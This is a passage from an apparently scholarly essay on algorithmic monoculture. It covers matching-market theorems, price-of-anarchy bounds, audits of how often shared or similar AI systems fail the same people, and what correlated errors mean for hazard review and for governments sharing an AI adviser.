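With uniform errors, 25 evaluations are enough for nearly every applicant to get at least one error close to the upper limit. The best error is then almost the same for everyone, and the cutoff rises to offset it. Peng and Garg prove that the same happens, in the limit, for any error whose maximum over many draws settles near a predictable value, which is roughly the case for distributions with tails thinner than the exponential. As the number of firms grows, the probability of getting a job approaches 1 for applicants good enough to deserve one and 0 for everyone else. This holds however noisy the private evaluations are, so with enough firms, independent evaluations can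 select applicants better than a shared algorithm that is much more accurate than any one firm.

It can take many judges to get close to the limit. For Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 25 errors still has a standard deviation of about 0.51, and the best of a thousand about 0.35. With only a handful of independent judges, the gain would be far smaller than in the theorem's limit.

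Peng and Garg tested the prediction on 2018 survey data from Texas. They trained 45 simple models, each using a different pair from ten personal characteristics, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, their stand-in for a good hire. From the 20 most accurate models they drew 50 sets of five with similar accuracy, and simulated five firms with 1,000 jobs each and 13,593 applicants. In 47 of the 50 sets, firms using five different models chose better than firms sharing any one of the five. In Californian data this was true of only 19 sets, although in 44 sets firms using different models did better than the average result from sharing one model. Peng and Garg suggest that the errors in California may not have met the theorem's condition.

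Applicants as a group do better under the shared algorithm. The number of jobs is the same either way, but someone who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets it at their favourite firm. Under independent evaluation, successful applicants often end up at a firm they like less. Sending more applications also helps under independent evaluation, because each one is another chance of a lucky estimate. If some applicants can apply to many more firms than others, the firms hire some weaker people who applied widely over stronger ones who did not, and independence loses part of its advantage.

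### When errors have heavy tails

The last column of the table shows the opposite pattern, in which more evaluations make the weaker applicant more likely to come out ahead. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, prove that this is a general result. They call a distribution long-tailed if, for any fixed amount d,

Pr[X > x + d | X > x] → 1 as x grows,

which means that an error already known to be very large is almost certain to be larger still by d. A Gaussian error above 3 standard deviations exceeds 4 only about 2% of the time. A Pareto error of the kind in the table that is above 10 exceeds 11 about 75% of the time, and one above 100 exceeds 101 about 97% of the time.

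The theorem, which Peng and Garg state for colleges and students, follows from this property in three steps:

1. Take two students whose true values differ by d. At a college with a very high cutoff, the weaker student needs an error larger by d than the stronger one does. If errors are long-tailed, the two students' chances of getting in are almost equal.
2. When there are many colleges, nearly all of them must have very high cutoffs. If many had low ones, more students would clear at least one than there are places.
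3. Nearly all admissions therefore come from colleges where true value hardly matters. In the limit every student has the same chance of a place, equal to the number of places divided by the number of students.

The colleges as a group therefore select no better than a lottery, although each college's own ranking still contains information. A single shared ranking would keep that information, so monoculture is better than polyculture when there are many evaluators and errors are long-tailed. This reverses the earlier result.

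Exponential errors fall between the two cases. In simulations with 2,000 students and 1,000 places, the chance that a student of a given quality got in hardly changed as the number of colleges grew. Peng and Garg leave open exactly how such intermediate distributions behave.

Both theorems in this later paper allow students to have any preferences and colleges to differ in size, provided no college has a disproportionate share of the places. However, the more general version of the favourable result has a stricter condition, that the variance of the best error must fall as a power of n, the number of colleges. Peng and Garg give the Gaussian as an example, but the variance of its best error falls only in proportion to 1/log n. For Gaussian errors, the result therefore depends on the earlier theorem, which assumes equal firms and random preferences.

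The paper illustrates the difference with school tests. The usual way to tell which of two students is more able is to compare their average marks over many tests, which works whenever the errors have a finite mean. A matching market instead compares their best marks. That also works when the errors are thin-tailed, but when they are heavy-tailed, the best marks reflect luck rather than ability.

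### Free choice and the factor of two

Peng and Garg compare markets in which firms cannot choose how they evaluate people. Kleinberg and Raghavan let firms choose, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this limits how bad the outcome can be. In an equilibrium, no firm can do better by changing only its own source of advice. The price of anarchy, which is the best achievable total value divided by the total value in the worst equilibrium, is at most 2 in this model for any number of firms and any menu of shared and private sources.

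The proof assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that every source of advice satisfies a condition Kleinberg and colleagues call stochastic consistency. Under this condition, given the two places that a pair of candidates occupy in the ranking and the positions of everyone else, the better candidate is at least as likely as the other to have the higher place. The Mallows model meets the condition because swapping two correctly ordered candidates always increases the number of wrongly ordered pairs. So does any ranking by score whose errors are independent and follow a Gaussian, Laplace, uniform or logistic distribution.

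The proof compares an equilibrium with the best possible arrangement:

1. Fix the order in which the firms hire, and for each firm look at the person it would hire in the best arrangement. If an earlier firm has already taken that person in the equilibrium, the candidate is "snatched". Otherwise the candidate is "available".
2. Suppose that snatched candidates make up at least half of the best total. Firms in the equilibrium have hired every one of them, so the equilibrium total is at least half the best. Here it matters that values are not negative, because the firms' other hires then cannot pull the total down.
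3. Suppose instead that available candidates make up more than half. Imagine that one firm switches, alone, to the advice it would use in the best arrangement. If its candidate is available, the firm hires either that person or someone higher on the same list. Stochastic consistency ensures that someone higher on the list is at least as good on average. Without it, a high-ranked person might still be free precisely because of being a poor candidate.
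4. Add up what all the firms would get by switching alone in this way. The sum is more than half of the best total. Since no firm gains by switching from an equilibrium, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

Kleinberg and colleagues find this reassuring, although a factor of 2 still allows firms to lose half of the attainable value. They show that no smaller bound is possible. Suppose ten firms choose between two shared lists of 1,024 candidates, of whom one is worth 1, another 0.8 and the rest nothing. List A always puts the best candidate first and orders the others at random. List B puts the two good candidates somewhere in its first ten places. If every firm uses B, they hire both, for a total of 1.8. If every firm uses A, they hire the best candidate but almost always miss the other, so the total is about 1, and no firm gains by leaving A alone. With more firms the ratio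 approaches 2. Every firm also uses the same list in the better outcome, so the loss in this example comes from relying on the wrong list and would not disappear if the firms just avoided sharing.

Without stochastic consistency, the loss can be far larger. Their construction for this case, applied to three firms, has six candidates worth 6, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0. The shared list ranks the candidate worth 3 first and the two worthless ones next. Each private list starts with the candidates worth 1, 2 and 6, in that order. A firm does equally well from either list, whatever the others do, so reducing the 6, the 2 and the 1 very slightly makes the shared list strictly better. All three firms then use it and get 3 in total, when their private lists would have given them almost 9. The gap grows in proportion to the number of firms.

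Kleinberg and colleagues call that example unrealistic, but they note that real advice, including advice from large language models, can be biased in ways that violate their condition. They therefore prove a bound for partial violations. If the wrong order of two candidates is at most 1/(1 − δ) times as likely as the right one, the price of anarchy is at most 1 + 1/(1 − δ)². This bound is 2.23 at δ = 0.1 and 5 at δ = 0.5.

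### Combining many judgments in one algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan use this bound to argue that monoculture is less harmful than Peng and Garg's result suggests. If a shared algorithm misses good people, a firm can profit by gathering its own information and hiring them. They also doubt that errors are independent in practice. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent, and different companies' algorithms train on overlapping data and use the same résumés and LinkedIn profiles. The more the errors overlap, the less firms gain by using different evaluators.

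Their third argument is that one algorithm can contain a polyculture. An ensemble is a single algorithm that combines the outputs of many. If firms share an ensemble that gives each applicant the highest score from any of its components, they hire people of the same quality as Peng and Garg's independent firms do. That quality approaches the best possible as the number of components grows.

Taking the average score is often better than taking the highest. With Gaussian errors, the average of ten estimates has a standard deviation of 0.32, which is smaller than that of the highest of a thousand. Averaging also avoids the reversal that Peng and Garg found for long-tailed errors, as long as the errors have a finite mean. Separate firms cannot average their estimates, because each acts without seeing the others'.

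Hedden and Raghavan checked the argument by simulation. They drew true values for 1,000 candidates from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, and gave every estimate a Gaussian error with standard deviation 0.5. They compared firms sharing one estimate of each candidate, firms with an independent estimate each, and firms sharing the average of the independent estimates. In one version, the firms took turns in random order and hired one person each. In the other, they had ten jobs each and filled them all at once through a stable matching. They scored each system from 0 (the firms hired the worst candidates) to 1 (they hired the best) and averaged the scores over 1,000 runs. For every number of firms, the shared average did best, independent estimates came close behind, and the single shared estimate did noticeably worse.

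When the shared system uses a single estimate, the people hired exceed the average candidate by 89% as much as the truly best people would, since 1/√(1 + 0.25) is 0.894. When it averages ten independent estimates, the figure is 99%. The gain is smaller if the errors are correlated. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging cannot remove the half of the error variance that the estimates share, so even an unlimited number of them gives only 94%. Correlated error is as much a problem for this ensemble as for the polyculture it replaces.

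Hedden and Raghavan question whether ensembling is practical, because a central designer would have to collect all the information that separate firms would have collected. One firm might give applicants a personality test and another might examine their social media accounts, but a designer who already had one of these might not think the other worth the cost. They reply by appealing again to the market, where any firm that found useful information the shared algorithm lacked could profit from it.

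### Competitors that converge without sharing

Competition does not always reward being different. In *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) describe companies that offer predictions to the public and want as many users as possible. Each user chooses at random among the companies that are right about them, or among all the companies if none is right. The companies don't share an algorithm, but they have the same data about users, and as those data improve, they can end up giving the same answers.

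In their example, the right answer is "yes" for 60% of users and "no" for 40%, and three companies at first cannot tell the users apart. If all three said "yes" to everyone, each would get a third of the users, so one of them does better by saying "no" to everyone and getting 40%. Every user then gets the right answer from one of the companies, even though each company is wrong for at least 40% of users. Statisticians call this minimum error rate the Bayes risk.

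Now suppose better data divide users into two equal groups, in which 40% and 80% of users need "yes". The Bayes risk falls to 30%. In the first group, one company still serves the minority. In the second, a company that said "no" would attract only 20% of the group, less than the third it gets by saying "yes" like the others. All three therefore say "yes", and the 20% who need "no", or 10% of all users, can get only a wrong answer. Users as a whole are worse off even though each company has become more accurate.

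Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a general rule for questions with two possible answers. Among users who look the same in the data, no company serves the minority if that minority makes up less than 1/m of them, where m is the number of companies. Six companies would have been enough to serve the neglected fifth in the example. In image classification experiments using features from five existing neural networks, they again found cases where better features left users with worse predictions. Users in the model gain from variety because they can find the company that is right about them, so people who cannot tell which answer is correct would not get this benefit.

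### Several models trained on the same data

Organisations that do want independent models may have only one dataset to train them on. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Jon Kleinberg (Raghavan's coauthor) and Reingold (2026) study how far training can make up for this. They want several models that are each accurate and seldom all wrong about the same case. If a model trained on fresh data gets some case wrong with probability q, then k models trained on k separate datasets all get it wrong with probability qᵏ. They aim to come close to qᵏ with one dataset.

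Whether this is possible depends on where the errors come from, and some come from the data. Suppose one qualified applicant in a thousand belongs to a group whose members look unlike other qualified people, and the models learn from 1,000 randomly chosen examples. There is a 37% chance that the examples include nobody from the group. In that case, nothing in the data distinguishes the group's members from unqualified people, and every model may reject them. With 7,000 examples, the chance of missing the group falls to about 0.1%.

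Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this cost. To bring the chance that all the models fail together down to γ, the dataset may have to grow by a factor proportional to log(1/γ). Training more models on the same data does not remove the need for more data. An accurate model can accept few unfamiliar cases, because most of them are unqualified. Together, the models therefore accept fewer than half of the unseen cases, and the one qualified case is equally likely to be any of them. The proof applies to fewer than 1/(2ε) models, where ε is the error rate permitted to each, so at 1% it covers up to 49.

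Other errors come from random choices made during training, such as the starting values of a model's parameters, and retraining on the same data can help with these. The method has to be replicable, which means that the prediction for a given case usually stays the same when the dataset changes but the random choices don't. Let s be the probability that the prediction changes between two datasets. If q is below one half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √s of datasets, the probability that k models trained with fresh random choices all fail on the case is at most (2q + √s)ᵏ. For example, if q is 5% and s is 1%, the probability that five models all fail is at most about 0.03% on at least 90% of datasets.

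Replicable methods need a lot of data, and Cohen and colleagues consider it more practical to split the data and train each model on a separate part when the number of models is modest. Each model then learns from fewer examples, but the models' errors are independent. In some settings, the chance that two models trained on separate halves are both wrong is lower than the error rate that can be guaranteed for a single model trained on all the data.

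Giving each developer separate data helps less if they all adapt the same pretrained base model. Suppose that one base model in ten has a blind spot that makes any product built on it wrong about a certain kind of case half the time, and that products built on the others are wrong 1% of the time. The average error rate is 5.9%. Five products with independently trained bases would all be wrong less than once in a million such cases, while five products built on a single base would all be wrong about once in 320.

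## Outcome homogenization: the same case failed by every decision-maker

That example is hypothetical. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a measure of outcome homogenization to find out how often real systems fail the same cases. Researchers have since used it to audit commercial software and a company that screens job applicants.

### The measure

The measure compares how often all the decision-makers fail the same person with how often they would do so by chance. If k decision-makers fail shares f₁, f₂, …, fₖ of the people they judge, then

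H = (share of people whom all k fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ).

The ratio divides the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share they would all fail if their failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance, and a ratio of 0 means everybody gets at least one good result. A failure can be a mistake or, where nobody can say what the right answer was, a rejection.

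Suppose that three banks each turn away 20% of the people who would repay a loan. If their mistakes are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of these people are turned away by all three. If the observed rate is instead 8%, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 8/0.8 = 10. The ratio would reach its maximum of 25 if the banks all turned away the same 20%.

Bommasani and colleagues divide by the chance rate because inaccurate decision-makers fail the same person more often simply by failing more people. However, the ratio still depends on accuracy in another way. For two decision-makers who each fail a share f of cases, and whose failures have correlation ρ,

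H = 1 + ρ(1 − f)/f.

At ρ = 0.5, the ratio is 3 if each decision-maker fails 20% of cases and 50.5 if each fails 1%. The ratio can therefore be very large because errors are rare, even if they are not unusually closely linked. An alternative in the paper's appendix avoids this by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the failure rate of the best one. This gives the share of the best decision-maker's failures that all the others repeat, which cannot exceed 100%. In the bank example, it is 8/20, or 40%.

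### Sharing data and sharing models

Bommasani and colleagues' component-sharing hypothesis is that systemic failures increase when deployed systems share components. They tested it for shared training data using three datasets: records of 1,000 German credit contracts, US census survey answers from 3.6 million people, and data on 21,790 American law students. For each dataset, they trained two or three models to predict different things about the same person, such as whether a census respondent had a job, health insurance or an income above a poverty line.

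Bommasani and colleagues compared groups of models trained on the same n examples with groups in which each model had its own n examples, drawn at random from the same source. They tested four types of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and averaged 25 trials for each setting. Models that shared examples generally failed the same people more often, although in some settings the difference vanished or reversed. Error rates were almost identical with shared and separate examples, so checking only accuracy would have missed the difference in shared failures.

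In the census data, the ratio of observed to expected shared failures was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. An auditor who compares only groups can therefore miss people whom every system fails. In a small example from the paper, two models both misjudge Alice and Bob and both judge Angelique and Bernardo correctly. Each model fails half of the four people, so if their failures were independent, we would expect both to fail one person in four. They both fail two in four, so the ratio for individuals is 2. If Alice and Angelique belong to one group and Bob and Bernardo to another, each model fails half of each group, and the ratio for groups is exactly 1.

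Bommasani and colleagues tested shared foundation models on images and text. For images, they trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They trained some from scratch and built others on CLIP, a model that had already learned from a large collection of captioned images. They built on CLIP either by probing, which leaves it unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on top, or by finetuning, which adjusts all of its parameters. The models trained from scratch overlapped most, followed by the probed models and then the finetuned ones. Under the hypothesis, probing should have given the most overlap, because the probed models have the most in common, and training from scratch should have given the least. Bommasani and colleagues conjecture that the models trained only on the celebrity photographs picked up the same peculiarities of that collection, and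 that CLIP's broader training helped the others avoid them.

For text, they adapted the language model RoBERTa to four classification tasks, including sorting news articles and detecting hate speech. Probing again led to more overlap than finetuning. BitFit, which leaves 99.92% of the base model's parameters unchanged, led to about as much overlap as finetuning, which changes them all. The number of shared parameters is therefore a poor guide to how often two products will fail together. The four text datasets had no people in common, so the researchers measured overlap only between groups, which they formed from the gendered words in each text.

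Cohen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that wide adoption of one foundation model worsens systemic exclusion. The image experiment does not support that. It suggests that a common base can reduce overlap if the alternative is for everyone to train on the same narrow dataset. None of the experiments had several models answer the same question about the same case, which is what happens when governments consult a shared adviser. Overlap would presumably be greater there, since a question that is hard for one model is often hard for another.

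### An audit of commercial systems

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) carried out this more direct kind of audit in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. They examined services that companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM sold between 2020 and 2022. The services recognized emotions in faces, recognized spoken commands or judged whether a text was positive or negative. For each task, three competing services had labelled the same examples, drawn from eleven datasets across the three tasks. These systems are now several generations old, so the figures describe that period.

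On all eleven datasets, the three services all got the same case wrong more often than expected if their errors were independent. The table shows six of the datasets, with ratios calculated from the published error rates.

| Task (dataset) | Error rate of best service | All three wrong, by chance | All three wrong, observed | Ratio | Share of best service's errors that the others repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
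| Facial emotion (EXPW) | 27.2% | 3.6% | 18.1% | 5 | 67% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 | 59% |
| Sentiment (IMDB) | 13.6% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 | 32% |
| Sentiment (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 | 59% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1.0% | about 260 | 53% |
| Spoken commands (AMNIST) | 1.5% | 0.001% | 0.2% | about 200 | 13% |

The ratios range from about 3 to about 260, but most of that spread reflects differences in accuracy. The last column varies much less. On ten of the eleven datasets, the other two services both failed on between about a third and two thirds of the cases that the best service got wrong. Consulting all three would have given a customer at least one correct answer in only about half of those cases.

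Improvements to individual services did little to change this. Toups and colleagues looked at every case where a service became at least half a percentage point more accurate from one year to the next. Examples that both competitors got wrong made up 27% of the errors the improving service could have corrected, but only about 10% of those it did correct. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service became 2.5 points more accurate on one set of reviews. It corrected 78 examples that all three services had got wrong, but made new mistakes on 78 others that its competitors already got wrong, so the number of systemic failures did not fall.

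Human experts also tend to fail on the same cases. Toups and colleagues compared two skin-cancer models with two board-certified dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. Both pairs failed together more often than expected by chance, and the dermatologists did so more than the models. On the darkest skin, the models were wrong together 8.2 percentage points more often than chance, while on the lightest they were wrong together slightly less often than chance. The dermatologists' tendency to fail together did not vary significantly with skin tone.

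### Hard cases

Decision-makers that share nothing can still fail on the same cases, because some cases are harder than others. Toups and colleagues found signs of this in dermatology images, where the models' errors overlapped when both dermatologists were wrong but looked independent when both were right. Similarly, all three services were more likely to fail on a photograph of a face when the ten people who labelled it disagreed. But the services also failed together on some faces that nearly all the labellers agreed on, so difficulty for humans is only part of the explanation.

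A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. It assumes that some cases are hard, that each decision-maker's failure rate on them is the same multiple of its overall rate, and that failures are independent once the difficulty of a case is known. To match the results for the commercial services, Toups and colleagues had to make about a quarter of cases hard and set the multiple at about 3.5, values they consider quite extreme.

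With those values, the three banks that each turn away 20% of good borrowers would turn away 70% of the hard cases and about 3.3% of the easy ones. All three would turn away 0.25 × 0.7³ + 0.75 × 0.033³, or about 8.6%, of good borrowers. That is nearly 11 times the chance rate, compared with 10 times in the original example, even though these banks share no software or data.

The ratio therefore doesn't identify the cause of the overlap, and how much overlap counts as excessive depends on the comparison. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that estimates of monoculture can nearly disappear depending on the analyst's choices. Toups and colleagues prefer to compare the overlap with what independent failures would produce, because difficulty depends on who is judging. A case might be hard for every model only because their developers made similar design choices or used data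 with the same gaps. Toups and colleagues also point out that the cause makes no difference to a person whom every system has failed. The cause still matters for preventing such failures, since a reviewer built from different components can correct a shared flaw but might find an inherently ambiguous case just as hard.

### Job applicants screened by one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about hiring. It uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software screened about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play short computer games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each employer's position, pymetrics trains a separate model to pick out people who play like the employer's current staff. The models therefore usually differ, but they come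 from one developer and reuse an applicant's game results for up to 330 days.

However many positions they applied to, applicants were rejected from all of them more often than independent decisions would predict. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any. If decisions were independent and every position had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would be about 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any.

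The 2026 audit compared its results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every employer ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess overlap in the audit may be distinctive of centralized algorithmic screening. But the economists had designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ways that any sensible employer would notice, so even employers deciding separately would tend to reject some of the same people. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the overlap comes from the shared vendor.

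Because the models always give the same answer to the same input, the researchers could also test what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. When the researchers limited each person to models that had judged similar applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

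### The exclusion argument and its critics

Creel and Hellman (2022) call rejection by every decision-maker systemic exclusion, and argue that it is unfair to the people it affects even if the shared algorithm is accurate overall. Bommasani, Creel and others (2022) draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that members of a just society must be able to relate to one another as equals. Being refused one job or loan does not threaten that, but being refused all of them does, because people without work, credit or education cannot take part in society as equals. The harm therefore increases sharply when the last opportunity disappears.

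Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, trace the problem to how a society arranges its opportunities. They use the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision point people must pass through to reach other opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and few people can get around it. In a thought experiment Fishkin took from Bernard Williams, warriors receive everything of value, and a contest at age sixteen decides who becomes one. Jain and colleagues argue that even if every child had the same training, the society would still offer too few ways to succeed. They want multiple paths, some of which depend on different qualities or values. By that standard, five companies with separately built algorithms might still form one bottleneck if all the algorithms look for the same qualities.

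Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm does not leave more people without jobs. Suppose 100 candidates apply to 90 firms that each hire one person. Ten candidates are left without a job whether the firms use one ranking or ninety. Rejection by one firm also doesn't mean rejection by all, since the next firm can hire the first firm's runner-up. If each firm instead hired everyone above a fixed score, independent evaluations would exclude fewer people, but only because the firms would hire more people in total.

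They also dispute the claim that monoculture makes it more likely that a whole social group will be shut out. Ninety algorithms are unlikely to all put the same group at the bottom, but a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second can still end up without a job if each firm hires only one person and has a different first choice. If nothing is known about the algorithms and every ranking is equally likely, any given group has the same chance of exclusion under monoculture and polyculture. Monoculture is riskier if all the available algorithms are severely biased, each against some group, and polyculture is riskier if none is severely biased.

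The pymetrics audit doesn't refute this reply. The company's models recommended anyone who scored above 0.5, so the number of recommendations wasn't fixed, but the number of jobs might still have been fixed. More independent models would have led employers to consider more people without necessarily hiring more. Hedden and Raghavan argue that passing the first screening has little value for someone who doesn't get the job. They accept, as a small caveat, that the reply is weaker if some searches fail because all firms interview the same top candidates, as in the simplest strategy that *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* considers.

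Their reply depends on the number of jobs being roughly fixed and on nobody being able to hold several at once. They give film awards as a contrasting example. Every jury can honour the same actor, so a shared ranking probably would exclude more people there. They leave open what happens in fields such as medicine and criminal justice.

### Dangers that no reviewer catches

Neither feature is present when the cases are hazards. If three safety reviewers each mistakenly pass 20% of dangerous organisms, the share that all three miss can range from zero, if their mistakes never coincide, to 20%, if their mistakes are identical. No quota requires a certain number of dangerous organisms to get through, so catching one doesn't mean missing another.

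The homogenization measure applies directly to this case if a failure means passing a dangerous organism. A ratio of 10 would then mean that 8% of dangerous organisms get past all three reviewers instead of 0.8%. This matters most where one reviewer's objection can stop a release, because a dangerous organism is then released only if every reviewer misses the danger.

The calculation should include only dangerous cases. Suppose one organism in ten is dangerous, and each of three reviewers independently misses 20% of the dangerous ones. Across all organisms, each reviewer wrongly passes 2%, and all three wrongly pass 0.08%. Dividing 0.08% by 2% × 2% × 2% gives a ratio of 100, even though the reviewers share no weakness. The ratio is high only because the calculation includes safe organisms, which no reviewer can wrongly pass.

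The benefit of adding reviewers depends heavily on why their errors overlap. The table gives the share of dangers that every reviewer misses when each misses 20%. The middle column uses the hard-case model with values that Toups and colleagues fitted to commercial services, and those values may not hold for safety reviews.

| Number of reviewers | Independent errors | A quarter of dangers are 3.5 times harder | Identical errors |
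|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8.6% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 4.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.7% | 20% |

When some dangers are harder to recognize than others, it takes ten reviewers to do slightly better than three independent ones, though each extra reviewer still helps.

Reviewers may also have limited resources, which brings back some of the scarcity in Hedden and Raghavan's argument. Suppose five laboratories can each test ten organisms thoroughly, and all use the same AI system's ranking to choose the most suspicious. Firms hiring from a shared list have to move down it when another firm hires a candidate, but the laboratories would not, so all five could test the same ten organisms and leave the eleventh untested. They could test fifty, but only if they agreed to divide the list.

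Overlap is also harder to measure for hazards than for job applicants. An employer's software keeps a record of everyone it rejects, but a dangerous organism that every reviewer misses looks safe until it does harm. Researchers would therefore have to test reviewers on organisms already known to be dangerous, and there may not be many. Bommasani and colleagues had a similar problem in their 2022 experiments. They had planned to include two more tasks for the celebrity photographs, but dropped them because the four models made so few errors that they never all failed on the same photograph.

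This problem gets worse as reviewers become more accurate. Suppose three reviewers each miss 1% of dangers, and the other two both repeat the same half of the best reviewer's misses, as the commercial services typically did. All three would then miss the same 0.5% of dangers, 5,000 times the rate for independent reviewers. A test with 100 known dangers would have about a 61% chance of including none that all three missed.

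## Which assumptions carry over from hiring to a common danger

Tests on known dangers can measure how often reviewers fail together, but they don't establish whether governments should share an adviser. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that employers may each gain by adopting a shared algorithm and still end up worse off when all of them do. Several assumptions behind their theorem, and behind the later bound of 2 on the loss, fail when governments face a danger that threatens everyone. The table compares these assumptions with two jobs a government might give an AI adviser.

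| Assumption in the hiring models | Judging whether one act is safe | Choosing which hazards to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else can hire a person whom one firm has hired | Fails, because every country gets the same outcome | Holds only if governments see and avoid one another's choices |
| Each firm cares only about its own hire | Holds in part, because governments want safety but also national advantage | Depends on what governments reward their agencies for |
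| Every firm has to choose somebody | Fails, because a government can refuse | Holds |
| No choice has a negative value (for the bound of 2 only) | Fails if the act is harmful | Holds, because a needless investigation only wastes effort |
| Firms know how accurate each ranking is | Doubtful, because there are few past cases | Doubtful for the same reason |
| The average total is the right measure of success | Can hide the chance of disaster | Can hide the chance of missing the worst hazard |

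### Nothing to run out of

The hiring theorem depends on the second firm having to take the next name down the shared list, but a yes-or-no decision about a single act has no second choice. If two governments ask whether to release a gene-drive mosquito, both can take the same answer. The theorem therefore can't show whether they would do better or worse with separate advisers. Whether a shared adviser helps depends on how many governments have to be wrong before the release happens. When one is enough, sharing can reduce the danger, as in the example where five governments adopted a single AI's answer.

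Kleinberg and Raghavan expected their findings to matter outside hiring, and wrote that decision-makers with highly correlated evaluations overlook "hidden gems" among job candidates, potential hit songs and budding entrepreneurs. In all three cases, several decision-makers choose from a large pool, and the loss is the good options that nobody picks. Some safety work is like this, as in the example of the five laboratories that could each test only ten organisms.

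### Two governments and three hazards

Suppose two governments can each investigate one of three hazards. Investigating a laboratory virus would avert harm worth 2, and investigating a gene-drive mosquito would avert harm worth 1. Investigating the third hazard, a mould that turns out to be harmless, would avert none. A second investigation of the same hazard adds nothing. The governments don't communicate, so each investigates the hazard at the top of its list.

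The rankings are the same as in the hiring example, with φ = 2 for the private ones and φ = 2.2 for the shared one. A private ranking puts the virus first 57.1% of the time, the mosquito 28.6% and the mould 14.3%. With independent rankings, the value the governments cover between them follows in three steps:

1. Both miss the virus with probability 0.429² = 18.4%, so at least one investigates it 81.6% of the time.
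2. Both miss the mosquito with probability 0.714² = 51.0%, so at least one investigates it 49.0% of the time.
3. The average value covered is 2 × 0.816 + 1 × 0.490 = 2.12.

If both governments follow the shared ranking, they always investigate the same hazard, and the average value is only that of the top-ranked hazard, 1.48.

| Arrangement | Chance that nobody investigates the virus | Average value covered |
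|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own ranking | 18.4% | 2.12 |
| One follows its own ranking, the other the shared one | 17.1% | 2.14 |
| Both follow the shared ranking | 39.8% | 1.48 |
| Both follow a shared ranking that is never wrong | 0% | 2.00 |
| They divide the shared ranking's top two hazards | 12.4% | 2.48 |
| They take turns with their own rankings | 11.6% | 2.48 |

The loss from sharing is about 30%, compared with 0.2% when firms hired from the same rankings. A more accurate adviser can't eliminate it. Even a perfect one would send both governments to the virus and neither to the mosquito, covering a value of 2.00, which is less than they cover with two mediocre rankings. The gap widens with more governments. Five with their own rankings would cover 2.79 on average, but five following the shared one would still cover 1.48.

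Dividing the list removes nearly all of this loss. If one government takes the top hazard and the other takes the second, the task becomes the hiring problem again, and the shared ranking gives 2.478 against 2.483 for private rankings. Most of the harm in the uncoordinated case therefore comes from duplicated effort rather than shared mistakes. Independent rankings help because they lead governments to choose different hazards by chance, which matters most where secrecy or mistrust keeps them from agreeing on who will examine which hazard.

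Governments that share an adviser but can't talk to each other could spread out by choosing at random. With this shared list, their best strategy is to take the top hazard about 60% of the time and the second hazard otherwise. This covers 1.88, which is better than 1.48 but still less than 2.12.

Governments might also expect an AI adviser to spread out their choices for them if they told it that other governments were consulting it. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do something similar in games of "coordinated divergence", where two players succeed only if they give different answers. Two users can never succeed if they give the same instructions to the same algorithm and it always gives the same answer to the same input.

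The experiment had twelve open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a colour. In one version, players only had to give a valid answer. In another, they had to give the same answer as a partner they couldn't communicate with, and in a third, a different answer from that partner. Ballestero and colleagues gave each task to 16 language models 50 times per version, and to 301 people in the United States. The table gives the average chance that two players gave the same answer.

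| Pair | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The copies responded to the incentive, matching about half as often as when they had no reason to differ. Their written reasoning often contained the right strategy, which was to choose something obscure, but copies of the same model tended to choose the same obscure thing. The rate of matching ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma3-27B, and reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did better than the others. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed its reasoning but had little effect on the results on average. Instructing models to list many valid answers and pick one at random helped but did not eliminate the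 problem.

The data date from November 2025, and developers have since released stronger models. The task also differs from choosing hazards, because any city, however obscure, was as good an answer as another, while a government that avoids the top hazard on its list works on one it ranks lower. Even so, copies collided three times as often as different models, which suggests that two governments with different advisers would duplicate less work, provided the advisers were about equally good.

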